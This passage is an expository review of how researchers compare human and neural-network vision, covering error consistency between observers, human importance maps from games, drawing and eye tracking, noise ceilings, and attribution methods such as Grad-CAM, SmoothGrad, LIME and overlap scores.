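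On all three kinds of picture, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another. The highest consistency, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. Consistency between people and networks was low. On the cue-conflict images, it was 0.068 for ResNet-50, a standard network, and 0.080 for AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, compared with 0.331 between people.

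Brain-like wiring did not make a network's mistakes more human-like either. CORnet-S has internal feedback loops, and its developers had presented it as the best available model of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Its error consistency was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. Better ImageNet accuracy did not reliably bring networks closer to people. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but accuracy made no difference on line drawings or cue-conflict images. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, more accurate networks were slightly less consistent with people, though this comparison used answers from only two people.

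These results seem to conflict with those of Mehrer and his co-authors, who trained a network ten times and changed only the starting weights. Those ten networks arranged images quite differently in their last layers, while the networks here had different designs and still failed on the same images. Geirhos and his co-authors left this discrepancy as an open question. Part of the explanation may be that a classifier's mistakes depend only on which category's region an image falls into, so two networks can place a photograph at quite different points within the dog region and both call it a dog.

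In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people in a darkened laboratory and compared them with the answers of 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, blurred pictures, rotated pictures and pictures with added noise. The networks varied in design and training objective, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to nearly a billion.

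The best networks now matched or beat people's accuracy on most image sets. On sketches, most networks still made highly similar errors and formed a single cluster, whether they had learned from labelled or unlabelled pictures and even if they used a transformer design. People formed a separate cluster. A few networks trained on very large collections fell between the two clusters, including CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned pictures, and two networks trained on 940 million pictures. Some of these were more consistent with people than with ordinary networks, which had not been true of any earlier network.

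The amount of data did not fully explain this. Another network, trained on 300 million images, was more accurate than people overall, but its errors were not very human-like. To test whether CLIP had simply learned from better labels, the team used it to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this network was no better than an ordinary ResNet-50.

On five of the 17 image sets, a network's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people. On the other 12, more accurate networks were no more consistent with people. Part of this difference may arise because a larger accuracy gap between a network and people lowers the highest error consistency they can reach. People were more accurate than the networks on the five sets, so a network that improved narrowed the gap. On the other 12, the networks were already more accurate than people, so further improvement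 widened it.

### The shortcut explanation

Geirhos and colleagues suggested in 2021 that such different networks fail on the same images because of the pictures they are trained on. A collection of photographs contains shortcuts, which are cues that happen to go with a label but don't define the object. For example, grass may be a good clue to cows, but it doesn't help a network recognize a cow on a beach. Any sufficiently flexible network trained on the same photographs can learn the same shortcuts, and it will fail on the same images when those shortcuts don't work.

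The team derived two predictions from this. Networks with the same design but very different training data should make less similar errors than networks with different designs and the same data. A network too restricted to use the usual shortcuts should also make less similar errors than a flexible one. They tested both predictions by measuring how consistent the errors of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 were with those of four other networks.

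| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Stylised | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (different design, same data) | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Another ResNet-50 (same design, Stylized-ImageNet as data) | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Small vision transformer (flexible) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 (restricted to tiny patches) | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

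Stylized-ImageNet contains the ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, which makes texture an unreliable clue. Training on it changed the errors far more than switching to VGG-16 did, except on silhouettes, where the two changes were almost the same size. The vision transformer's errors were also closer to ResNet-50's than BagNet-9's were on every set, though only slightly on cue-conflict images. The researchers acknowledged that the exceptions might mean the hypothesis was wrong.

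The two comparisons expected to give a low $\kappa$ also involve the networks that probably differ most from ResNet-50 in accuracy. A network trained on repainted photographs should do much better on stylised pictures, and one that sees only tiny patches should do worse on silhouettes. Some of the drop in $\kappa$ could therefore come from these differences in accuracy. But falls such as 0.68 to 0.10 on line drawings are large, and the shortcut hypothesis is still a reasonable explanation. If it is right, agreement between networks comes largely from their shared training photographs and is no reason to expect them to agree with people.

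### Error bars

None of these comparisons included a good estimate of how much the scores might vary by chance, and kappa is a noisy measure. Suppose the two observers in the earlier example had labelled 160 images, the number of line drawings in the 2020 study. Each would have made eight errors, and if they shared four of them, $\kappa$ would again be 0.47. One more shared error would raise it to 0.61, and one fewer would lower it to 0.34.

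Klein and colleagues supplied the missing estimate by bootstrapping. This method draws a new set of images at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, recalculates $\kappa$, and repeats the process thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. For two equally accurate observers with a true $\kappa$ of 0.5, they found that the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study. With few images and very high accuracy, the estimates of $\kappa$ were also too low on average.

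They then recalculated the 2021 results. The main finding, that people are more consistent with one another than networks are with people, still held. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, because each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours. They found the same problem in Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour. CLIP came first, but any of the top ten could have been second.

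This limits what we can conclude from the older results. The difference between 0.066 for CORnet-S and 0.080 for AlexNet is too small to mean anything, but the difference between either and 0.331 is probably real. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 answers per observer, on images hard enough to keep accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%. The cue-conflict experiment collected 1,280 answers from each person, but the line-drawing and silhouette experiments each collected only 160 per person.

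### Networks that outperform people

By 2025 the usual distortions had become too easy for networks, partly because training pictures taken from the web already included blur, noise and similar damage. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding photographs as mosaics of other photographs or covering them with patches cut from unrelated pictures. They tested 58 networks and 19 people, with 16 categories as before. The best network averaged 67.5% correct, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person.

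Error consistency between networks and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, although the paper's main text gives 0 to 0.4. The researchers concluded that networks had become more accurate without becoming more human-like. On the patched pictures, some networks were right even when almost none of the object was visible, perhaps because they used the background.

It is hard to say how far below human level these values are, because each participant saw a different set of images. With only one human answer per image, there was no way to calculate how consistent people were with one another.

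Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, do have a human figure for comparison. They studied Gestalt grouping, the tendency of human vision to organise parts into wholes, by testing 45 models on four tasks. They could measure error consistency only on recognising objects from filled silhouettes, because the other tasks lacked either a correct answer or individual human responses. They used 80 of the silhouettes from the earlier research, with answers from the same ten people.

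They compared each model with the whole panel at once. If $m_i$ is 1 when the model gets image $i$ right and 0 when it doesn't, and $p_i$ is the share of the ten people who got it right, then

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(m,p)}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where Cov is the covariance, which is high when the model tends to be right on the images most people find easy and wrong on the ones they find hard. The results were within 0.013 of those from comparing the model with each person separately and averaging.

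Pairs of people had an average $\kappa$ of 0.489, ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of those reached the human average. All four were closed commercial models, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest scores were between 0.54 and 0.59. The person who agreed most with the other nine scored 0.616, so Athreya and Malladi describe these models as level with people and not superhuman. The other 30 models that were more accurate than people had a median score of 78% of the human average.

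They took this as evidence that accuracy and human-likeness are separate properties and that accuracy does not constrain $\kappa$. This is only partly true, because accuracy limits how high $\kappa$ can be. The people recognised about 72% of the silhouettes on average. A model that recognised 95% could reach a $\kappa$ of at most about 0.24 with a person at that level, even if the person also missed every silhouette it missed. Some of the most accurate models may therefore have had a low $\kappa$ because they made so few mistakes.

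The finding for the four leading models still matters because it is the clearest exception to the pattern Geirhos and his co-authors found in 2020. But it is based on 80 images of one kind, and Claude Opus 4.6's confidence interval included the human figure. The models' rankings also agreed only weakly across the four tasks, so a model that fails where people fail on silhouettes may not group colours or objects the way people do.

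### Images that divide people

Measuring error consistency requires a correct answer for each image, and some images don't have an obvious one. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, asked whether networks are uncertain about the images that people disagree about. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 tiny pictures in ten categories with labels from 51 people, and the 3,572 test pictures from FER+, a larger collection of faces in which up to ten people judged the emotion each face shows. They trained eight networks from three families and sorted every image by whether the people were unanimous and whether the networks were.

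| | Networks unanimous | Networks divided |
|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10H: people unanimous** | 33.1% | 2.6% |
| **CIFAR-10H: people divided** | 50.4% | 13.9% |
| **FER+: people unanimous** | 22.8% | 5.2% |
| **FER+: people divided** | 33.5% | 38.5% |

On 5,044 of the CIFAR-10H images, about half, people disagreed but all eight networks gave the same answer. That answer was wrong for only eight of those images. On the faces, the networks' shared answer was wrong for 103 of 1,195 such images. The networks were unanimous on 93% of the CIFAR-10H images that people agreed about and on 78% of those that divided people, so agreement among the networks is a poor guide to whether an image is ambiguous.

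The CIFAR-10H figures probably exaggerate the difference, because 51 people are much less likely to be unanimous than eight networks. If every observer independently made mistakes on 2% of the images, all 51 people would be right on only 36% of them, and all eight networks on 85%. The actual shares of unanimous images were 35.7% and 83.5%. Careless clicks can't explain all the disagreement among people, since their second choices tended to be sensible alternatives, such as horse for deer or dog for cat. The FER+ figures are better evidence because the two groups were similar in size.

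Singh and Pakrashi also used measures that depend less on group size. They correlated how evenly people's votes were spread with each network's uncertainty, calculated from the probabilities it assigned. The correlations were 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on the faces. The face labels used in training came from several people's votes, which may have raised the correlations, although the two datasets differ in many other ways. Training on both datasets used a single label per image, so the networks had no way to learn that people disagreed about an image.

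### Which class gets mistaken for which

Two observers who fail on the same images may still make different mistakes. A confusion matrix captures this by recording how often pictures in each category receive each label. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, examined whether these confusions run more in one direction than the other. If an observer calls 30% of cats dogs but only 2% of dogs cats, the pair is asymmetric by 0.28. Psychologists have long known that human similarity judgements are asymmetric too, since people consider a robin more similar to a bird than a bird is to a robin.

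The study compared about 83,000 human answers to pictures in 16 categories, with 12 kinds of distortion, against the answers of standard networks and networks trained on distorted pictures. People had some asymmetry in 71% of the 120 pairs of categories, and networks in 54%. In the pairs that had any, the average asymmetry was 0.042 for people and 0.141 for networks. People's confusions were spread over many categories, while networks under difficult conditions tended to give pictures of many different things the same few labels.

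Accuracy did not explain this. The standard networks were about as accurate as people but had much stronger asymmetries. Networks trained on a single type of distortion or on a mixture of noise were more accurate than people, and their total asymmetry was close to the human level. But they reached that total differently, with asymmetries slightly weaker than people's in only 50% to 58% of pairs. In simulations with accuracy held equal, concentrated and spread-out confusions had opposite effects on the trade-off between the information in the answers and the number of errors.

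The measure of breadth counts a pair as asymmetric if there is any difference, however small. A single slip by a tired participant can be enough, so carelessness may explain some of the weak asymmetries that people show across many pairs. Such slips are a less likely explanation for the strength of the networks' asymmetries, because a few of them would not make an observer give the same wrong label to a large share of the pictures in a category.

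## Collecting human judgements of which image regions matter

Two observers can mislabel the same photograph while relying on different parts of it, so comparing their errors doesn't show which parts they used. Human importance maps record this for people by giving each part of a picture a value for how much it mattered. The parts people say matter, the parts they look at and the parts they need to recognise the object can all differ, so different experiments can produce quite different maps of the same photograph.

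### Marking regions to teach a partner

The largest collection of maps comes from an online game called ClickMe. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) ran it for nearly eight months in 2017 and describe it in *Learning what and where to attend*. An earlier game, Clicktionary, had paired two people, one of whom uncovered parts of a photograph until the other could name the object. Finding partners for everyone was difficult, and Clicktionary covered only a few hundred images. ClickMe replaced the guesser with a neural network. A round went like this:

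1. The player saw an ImageNet photograph with the name of its category written above it.
2. The player clicked and moved the mouse over the parts most useful for recognising the object. After the first click, the game painted a 14-by-14-pixel patch wherever the cursor went, so players could not pick out isolated specks.
3. The network saw only the painted parts, with each patch enlarged to 21 by 21 pixels, and tried to name the object.
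4. The round ended when the right category was among the network's five best guesses, or after seven seconds. Quicker successes earned more points, and the top scorers won gift cards.

A pixel's value in the finished map is the share of players who painted it. The game's 1,235 participants produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, an average of about 2.4 maps per image. Players nearly always painted the faces of animals, even snakes. On vehicles they favoured the front, the wheels and the cockpit.

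These maps show what people choose to point out to a partner, in a hurry, when they already know the answer, which may differ from what they used to recognise the object themselves. Players might also have learned which parts the network responded to, in which case the maps would partly describe the network. Linsley and colleagues found little sign of this. Their 200 most frequent players succeeded in 53.64% of their rounds in the first half of their play and 53.61% in the second. Ten images appeared in both games, and the two sets of maps correlated at 0.59, about as well as Clicktionary's maps matched one another across experiments. Ten images is a small sample, but the flat success rate is good evidence that players weren't adapting to their partner.

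### Drawing and rating regions

Researchers can also ask people directly which regions matter. In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) had 25 people draw a polygon around the part of a scene they considered most relevant for naming the scene. The researchers counted how many polygons contained each pixel. In *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021) showed people small circular patches taken from a 12-by-12 grid over each picture. Nine people per picture rated how recognisable each patch was on a six-point scale.

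People who draw on the image see the whole scene and can choose a region because of what surrounds it. Raters see each patch alone, so they may give a patch of plain sand a low rating even if the expanse of sand makes the scene a desert. Both procedures record opinions, and people may not know which parts of a picture they rely on. They may mark the whole object because it seems the obvious answer, or mark far more than they need.

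### Recording where people look

Eye tracking records where people look instead of asking them which regions matter. A camera follows the eye while a person views a picture, and software picks out the fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Müller and colleagues discarded fixations shorter than 180 milliseconds because the viewer is probably still getting oriented during these. They weighted the area around each remaining fixation, giving more weight to longer fixations and less to points farther from the centre, then added up the weights across participants.

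The resulting map shows where viewers pointed their sharpest vision. It can include things they didn't need, because viewers look at people, conspicuous objects and the centre of the picture whatever the task. Viewers of the lighthouse photographs, for example, also looked at boats. The map can also omit things viewers did use, because they grasp the general nature of a scene before their eyes move. Some fixations are guesses, in which a viewer checks a likely spot for an object and doesn't find it.

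### Testing recognition from fragments

To find out which parts of a picture people need, an experimenter has to change the picture and test whether they can still recognise it. One such test shows only the parts that a map ranks highest. Linsley and colleagues revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels in 80 photographs, half of them of animals, and hid the rest behind scrambled noise. Participants saw each picture for 400 milliseconds and had another 150 milliseconds to say whether it contained an animal. One group of 60 saw the parts ranked highest by ClickMe maps, and another 60 saw those ranked highest by Salicon, a collection of maps based on people's mouse movements while they viewed pictures with no particular task. The ClickMe group reached its best accuracy with only 6% of the picture visible, while the Salicon group needed to see the whole picture to reach its best.

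This shows that the regions ClickMe players painted are enough for telling animals from other things, a much coarser task than naming a breed of dog. It also links the regions people say matter to the regions that help them, which other experiments have not always found. Zhang and colleagues (2019) cut complex scenes into 50 pieces and asked people to rank the pieces by relevance. Most ranked the pieces of the main object first. A new group then saw the pieces one at a time, and needed fewer of them when a network had chosen the order than when people had. The network had ranked some of the background highly.

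Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, a follow-up to the drawing experiment. They kept only the 5% of each picture that a map marked as most important, and asked new participants whether that fragment matched a label, such as "desert". Participants were wrong about roughly 8% of the fragments from people's drawings or gaze, and 12% to 14% of those from two methods of computing a network's attribution maps. The two results may differ because of the ranking procedure, since people who could draw freely included much of the surroundings.

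The opposite test removes part of an image and measures the effect. Wen, Skaza and colleagues (2026) did this with whole objects in *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps*. An image editor erased one object at a time, people described the original scene and each altered version, and a language model scored how similar the descriptions were. The researchers treated the object whose removal changed the descriptions most as the most important. For 307 photographs, descriptions from two separate groups of five people gave the same top object 73% of the time.

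Wen and colleagues describe two ways this method can go wrong. First, people still describe a birthday party as one after the cake is removed, because the candles and hats remain, so removing each object in turn may suggest that none of them matters. Second, removing an object can create a strange new picture. If the table is removed from a scene of two people fighting and its bottles are left hanging in the air, viewers will mention the bottles, and the table will get a high score that has nothing to do with the fight.

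Tests of sufficiency and necessity can therefore give opposite results for the same region. *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks* (2025) found that people still recognise actions well when either the body or the background is missing, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), 165 participants recognised 93% of intact objects and 85% to 87% of partly hidden ones. A map of only the regions people need might be almost blank for many photographs.

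### Object outlines as a stand-in

All of these experiments take time and money, so researchers sometimes use the object's outline instead. Some large photograph collections, such as Microsoft's COCO, already come with outlines that show which pixels belong to each object. Linsley and colleagues used such outlines to check whether networks' attention fell on the object.

An outline of a dog gives the same value to its head and its flank, and no value to anything around it. In the invented example of the clipped dogs, a network that relied on fur would fit the outline just as well as a person who marked the head. The detail inside the outline seems to be useful. Linsley and colleagues trained one network with ClickMe maps, and it mislabelled 49% of test images. Another, trained with plain rectangles drawn around the same maps, mislabelled 58%.

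The outline works better as a substitute in some pictures than in others. Participants who drew regions on photographs of lighthouses and windmills mostly selected just the object, and some traced each blade of the windmill. A photograph of a desert, however, has no object to outline.

### Three human maps of the same scenes

The 2023 drawing experiment was part of a larger comparison in which 25 people sorted the same 60 scenes three times into six categories: lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. The first time, an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The second time, they deliberately looked at the parts that mattered most for their decision. The third time, they also drew a polygon. Müller and colleagues then computed attribution maps for the convolutional network ResNet-152 using Grad-CAM, a common method.

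They kept only the top 5% of the picture in each map and measured what fraction of that area two maps shared. Two regions placed at random would share 5% of their area on average.

| Maps compared | Lighthouses, windmills | Offices, dining rooms | Deserts, wheat fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary looking and deliberate looking | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Ordinary looking and drawing | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
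| Deliberate looking and drawing | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Network and ordinary looking | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Network and deliberate looking | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Network and drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

With the same people, pictures and network, the network's agreement with people on lighthouses and windmills was 0.37 or 0.53, depending on the task. For deserts and wheat fields, drawing gave the lowest agreement instead of the highest, though the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. A study that used only drawings of single objects would make this network look considerably more human than one that tracked people's eyes in a room.

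People's maps differed more as the scenes became less centred on one object. Across all participants, the drawings covered 74% of the average indoor scene, while the regions people looked at in ordinary viewing covered 19%. Some people drew around a computer screen, some around the desk and some around nearly the whole office. In deserts, some selected all the sand and others an arbitrary patch of it.

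Two human maps can overlap little without either being wrong. In the follow-up, participants had to tell deserts from wheat fields using the 5% fragments. They made errors on 12.9% of the fragments from deliberate looking and 10.4% of those from drawing, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the two kinds of fragment shared only 0.30 of their area. Almost any piece of sand is enough to recognise a desert, so people can pick different pieces and all be right. A network could also pick another good piece and score close to zero against either map.

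The experiment is limited because it used only six categories and everyone did the tasks in the same order, so they already knew the pictures when they drew. But Langlois and colleagues, using other tasks and many more people, also found that maps changed with the task. They collected six kinds of human map for the same 25 images. Three came from eye tracking while people viewed the images freely, searched for a named object, or searched for whatever stood out. The others came from the patch ratings, a test of whether people noticed a dot move slightly, and a test of remembering where a dot had been. Correlations between the maps ranged from 0.14 to 0.86. The three eye-tracking maps were the most alike, and the dot-memory maps barely resembled them.

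### Measuring how reliable the maps are

Two human maps can also differ by chance, because different people took part or the same people were careless. To distinguish chance differences from real differences between tasks, researchers measure reliability, usually by splitting the participants in half and comparing the two halves. *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) demonstrates the method with 25 people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images looked. The calculation for importance maps is the same, except that the two halves' values are correlated across the parts of a picture.

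They divided the participants at random into groups of 12 and 13, averaged each group's ratings for every image, and correlated the two sets of averages. They repeated this with 20 random splits and combined the results, which gave a correlation of 0.50.

That figure describes a group of about 12 people, and an average over 25 is steadier. The Spearman–Brown correction estimates how reliable the whole group is from the correlation $r$ between its halves:

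$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r} = \frac{2 \times 0.50}{1 + 0.50} = 0.67$$

A reliability of 0.67 means that about two thirds of the variation in the average ratings reflects real differences between images, and the rest depends on who happened to take part. Even a perfect model could predict only these real differences, so its correlation with the ratings would be the square root of the reliability, $\sqrt{0.67}$, or 0.82. This noise ceiling is higher than the correlation between the halves because both halves are noisy, whereas a perfect model's predictions are not.

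Real models' predictions do vary between training runs. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten copies of each of their models from different random starts, and for one design the copies' predictions correlated with one another at 0.91. A single copy could therefore be expected to reach a correlation of at most $\sqrt{0.67 \times 0.91}$, or 0.78.

The same reasoning applies to the six tasks that Langlois and colleagues compared. Each kind of map was fairly reliable, with split-half correlations between 0.63 and 0.92. If the two least reliable tasks had measured the same thing, their maps should have correlated at 0.63 or more. A correlation of 0.14 is far below that, so chance can't explain why the maps differed.

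### Dividing by the ceiling

Researchers often divide a network's score by a measure of how well people agree, so that 1 stands for the best possible result. The result therefore depends on which measure they choose. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, split the ClickMe players into halves 1,000 times and found an average correlation of 0.66 between the halves. They divided each network's correlation with the human maps by 0.66. Their best-matching standard network scored 0.38, so its raw correlation must have been about 0.25.

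But Fel and colleagues compared the networks with the average map of all the players, not half of them. The Spearman–Brown correction raises 0.66 to 0.80, and the square root of 0.80 gives a ceiling of 0.89. Against this ceiling, the same network scores 0.28. The ranking of the networks would not change, because every score is divided by the same number. But on their scale, a perfect model could score about 1.35, not 1.

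Linsley and colleagues compared maps from two players chosen at random. The maps had an average correlation of 0.58 for the same image and 0.18 for two different images. The researchers divided network scores by 0.58, so a map that contained nothing specific to the photograph could still score about 0.31.

Dividing by the ceiling also treats all disagreement among people as noise. Suppose a network's map correlates at 0.45 with the average human map on two photographs. On one, the average maps from two halves of the human group correlate at 0.80, which gives a ceiling of 0.94 and a score of 0.48 after division. On the other, the two halves' maps correlate at only 0.20, perhaps because a few people chose the desk and a few the computer. The ceiling drops to 0.58 and the network's score rises to 0.78. The network's score is much higher on the second photograph only because people had several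 sensible ways to answer.

Adding more participants can cause the opposite problem. Suppose 50 people mark exactly a dog's head and another 50 exactly its tail, each covering 5% of the picture. Any two random halves of the group will have nearly the same average map, so the ceiling will be close to 1. Yet each person's map correlates with the average at only 0.69, as does the map of a network that relies on the head alone. A map that highlights both head and tail scores almost 1, although nobody marked both. Researchers could spot this by also reporting how well each person matches the rest of the group, as Athreya and Malladi did for errors on silhouettes.

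## Computing which regions a network relies on, and scoring the overlap of two maps

A network's attribution maps change with the method, much as people's maps of a scene changed with the task. Some methods measure sensitivity, or how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others measure contribution, or how much of the output a region accounts for. Hiding a region tests whether it is necessary for the answer, and showing only that region tests whether it is sufficient.

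These questions can have different answers for the same network and photograph. Suppose a network recognises dogs by the head or the tail, and its score for "dog" is

$$s=\min(1,\;h+t)$$

where $h$ is 1 if the head is fully visible and 0 if it is hidden, and $t$ is the same for the tail. With both in view, the score is 1. Fading the head slightly leaves it at 1, so the network isn't sensitive to the head. Hiding the head altogether also leaves it at 1, so the head isn't necessary. Yet the head is sufficient, because the score is still 1 when everything else is hidden. A blank map and a map with a bright head could both be accurate.

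### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest method needs a photograph, a category and access to the network's weights. The researcher runs the photograph through the network, then uses backpropagation, the calculation that guides changes to the weights during training, to find the slope of the category's score $S$ with respect to each pixel value:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

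A large slope means a small change in that value would change the score a lot. Each pixel has three slopes, for red, green and blue, and the researcher combines them into one number.

Slopes measure only how sensitive the score is to each pixel. In a model that only multiplies pixels by weights and adds the results, the slopes are the weights, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Every photograph then gets the same map, even one where the heavily weighted pixels are black and add nothing to the score. Multiplying each slope by the pixel's value measures the pixel's contribution instead.

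Gradient maps of deep networks also tend to look like speckle. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that the slopes fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. Their remedy is to add random noise to the photograph, compute the map, repeat this many times and average the maps:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(x+g_i),\qquad g_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

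According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), a noise level $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range gave the sharpest maps. However, the averaged map describes a neighbourhood of noisy images rather than the photograph alone. Smilkov and colleagues also acknowledged that the maps might improve for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

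### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid $A^k$ records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. The researcher averages the slopes of the class score over each grid to get a weight for that pattern, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

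Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If a fur pattern has a value of 3 on the dog's flank and a weight of 0.5, it adds 1.5 there. If a grass pattern has a value of 4 on the lawn and a weight of −0.2, the lawn gets −0.8, which ReLU changes to 0.

This measures how much each cell contributes to the class score. In networks such as ResNet-50, which average each grid and take a weighted sum, the cell values before the ReLU step add up exactly to the class score, apart from a constant. However, the locations are approximate because each cell also responds to a wide area around its own position. The map is also coarse. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, ResNet-50's final grid is 7 by 7, and the researcher enlarges it to cover the picture. Re Depaolini and Hasson add that some patterns get high weights because they are useful for nearly any picture,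 regardless of what this one shows.

### Masking patches

Masking works without access to the network's weights. The researcher hides a patch of the picture, runs the network again and records how far the output drops. Re Depaolini and Hasson centred squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide on every pixel in turn, set the covered pixels to zero and averaged the three drops in output. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this takes 150,528 runs per network. Processing one picture with 60 networks took about two hours.

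The method tests whether a region is necessary, so it would give a blank map for the network that accepts either a head or a tail, unless one square covered both. Wen and colleagues ran into the same problem with people, who still recognised a birthday party without the cake.

Hiding a patch also requires filling it with something. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argue in *EvalAttAI* that replacing pixels with an arbitrary value creates sharp contrasts that were absent from the network's training images. The output may therefore fall as much because of the unfamiliar square as because of the missing content. Some researchers retrain the network on masked images to avoid this, but then the map describes a different network.

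### LIME's stand-in for the network

LIME replaces the network, for one photograph, with a formula simple enough to read. Re Depaolini and Hasson applied it as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into at most 150 patches of similar colour and texture, called superpixels.
2. Make 1,200 copies. In each copy, keep every patch with a probability of 0.7 and paint the rest in the photograph's average colour.
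3. Run all the copies through the network and record its outputs.
4. Fit a linear formula, $g(z)=\beta_0+\sum_k\beta_k z_k$, to those outputs, where $z_k$ is 1 if patch $k$ is visible and 0 if not. Copies with fewer hidden patches count for more.
5. Colour each patch according to its $\beta_k$.

The result is each patch's average contribution across many partly hidden versions of the picture. It describes the network only if the formula reproduces the network's outputs. Researchers measure this with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outputs that the formula captures.

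The head-or-tail network shows how this can go wrong. If all copies count equally, the best linear formula gives the head and the tail 0.3 each, which looks sensible. But $R^2$ is only 0.46, and the formula predicts a score of 0.49 for a picture with neither head nor tail, where the network's score is 0. A linear formula can't represent a rule that either part is enough. Re Depaolini and Hasson's networks had average fits from about 0.43 to 0.60, so their LIME maps are weak evidence on their own. Retraining the same network still gave similar LIME maps, with correlations of roughly 0.85 for most designs, so a map can be reproducible even when the formula behind it fits poorly.

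### The smallest set of pixels that keeps the answer

Testing sufficiency means looking for a small part of the picture that still gets the same label. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) did this in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* with a program called ReX. It splits the picture into four parts, hides them in every combination and checks which combinations keep the network's original top label. It then divides the parts in those combinations more finely and tests again, giving more credit to pixels that recur in successful combinations. After 20 rounds from different random splits, ReX ranks the pixels by credit and restores them in that order until the original label returns.

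Running the network on the resulting set confirms that it is sufficient, at least with the rest of the picture set to the chosen fill value. The set is only approximately the smallest, because finding the true minimum would take too much computation. The network may also give its answer with very low confidence. There may be several such sets, as with the head and the tail, so two networks whose sets don't overlap might both be able to use either region.

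### Scoring the overlap of two maps

Rank correlation puts all the positions in each map in order of importance and measures how well the two orders match. It uses the whole map, including the parts that neither network needs. Intersection-over-union (IoU) keeps only the top few per cent of each map and divides the area in both selections, $A\cap B$, by the area in either:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

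Two random selections of 5% have an IoU of about 0.03, and two of 25% about 0.14. IoU is also stricter than the shared fraction that Müller and colleagues used to compare human and network maps. Their shared fraction of 0.53 between the network and people's drawings of lighthouses and windmills corresponds to an IoU of 0.36.

Average precision compares a map with an outline of the object and needs no cut-off. The researcher ranks the map's positions from most to least important and goes down the list. At each position inside the outline, they calculate the share of positions so far that are inside it. Finally, they average these shares. A perfect map scores 1, and a random map scores about the share of the picture that the object covers.

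An invented example shows how much these scores can differ. In a photograph divided into a 4 by 4 grid, a dog fills the middle two rows, with its head on the left and its body on the right. Each map ranks the cells from 1 (least important) to 16, with the top quarter in bold.

| | Map A | | | | Map B | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sky** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| **Dog** | **16** | **15** | 12 | 11 | 12 | 11 | **16** | **15** |
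| **Dog** | **14** | **13** | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | **14** | **13** |
| **Grass** | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The rank correlation is 0.56, which many researchers would call moderate agreement. The IoU of the top quarters is 0 because map A ranks the head highest and map B ranks the body highest. The IoU of the top halves is 1. Both maps have perfect average precision against the dog's outline, but ranking a single patch of grass above everything else would lower it to 0.77.

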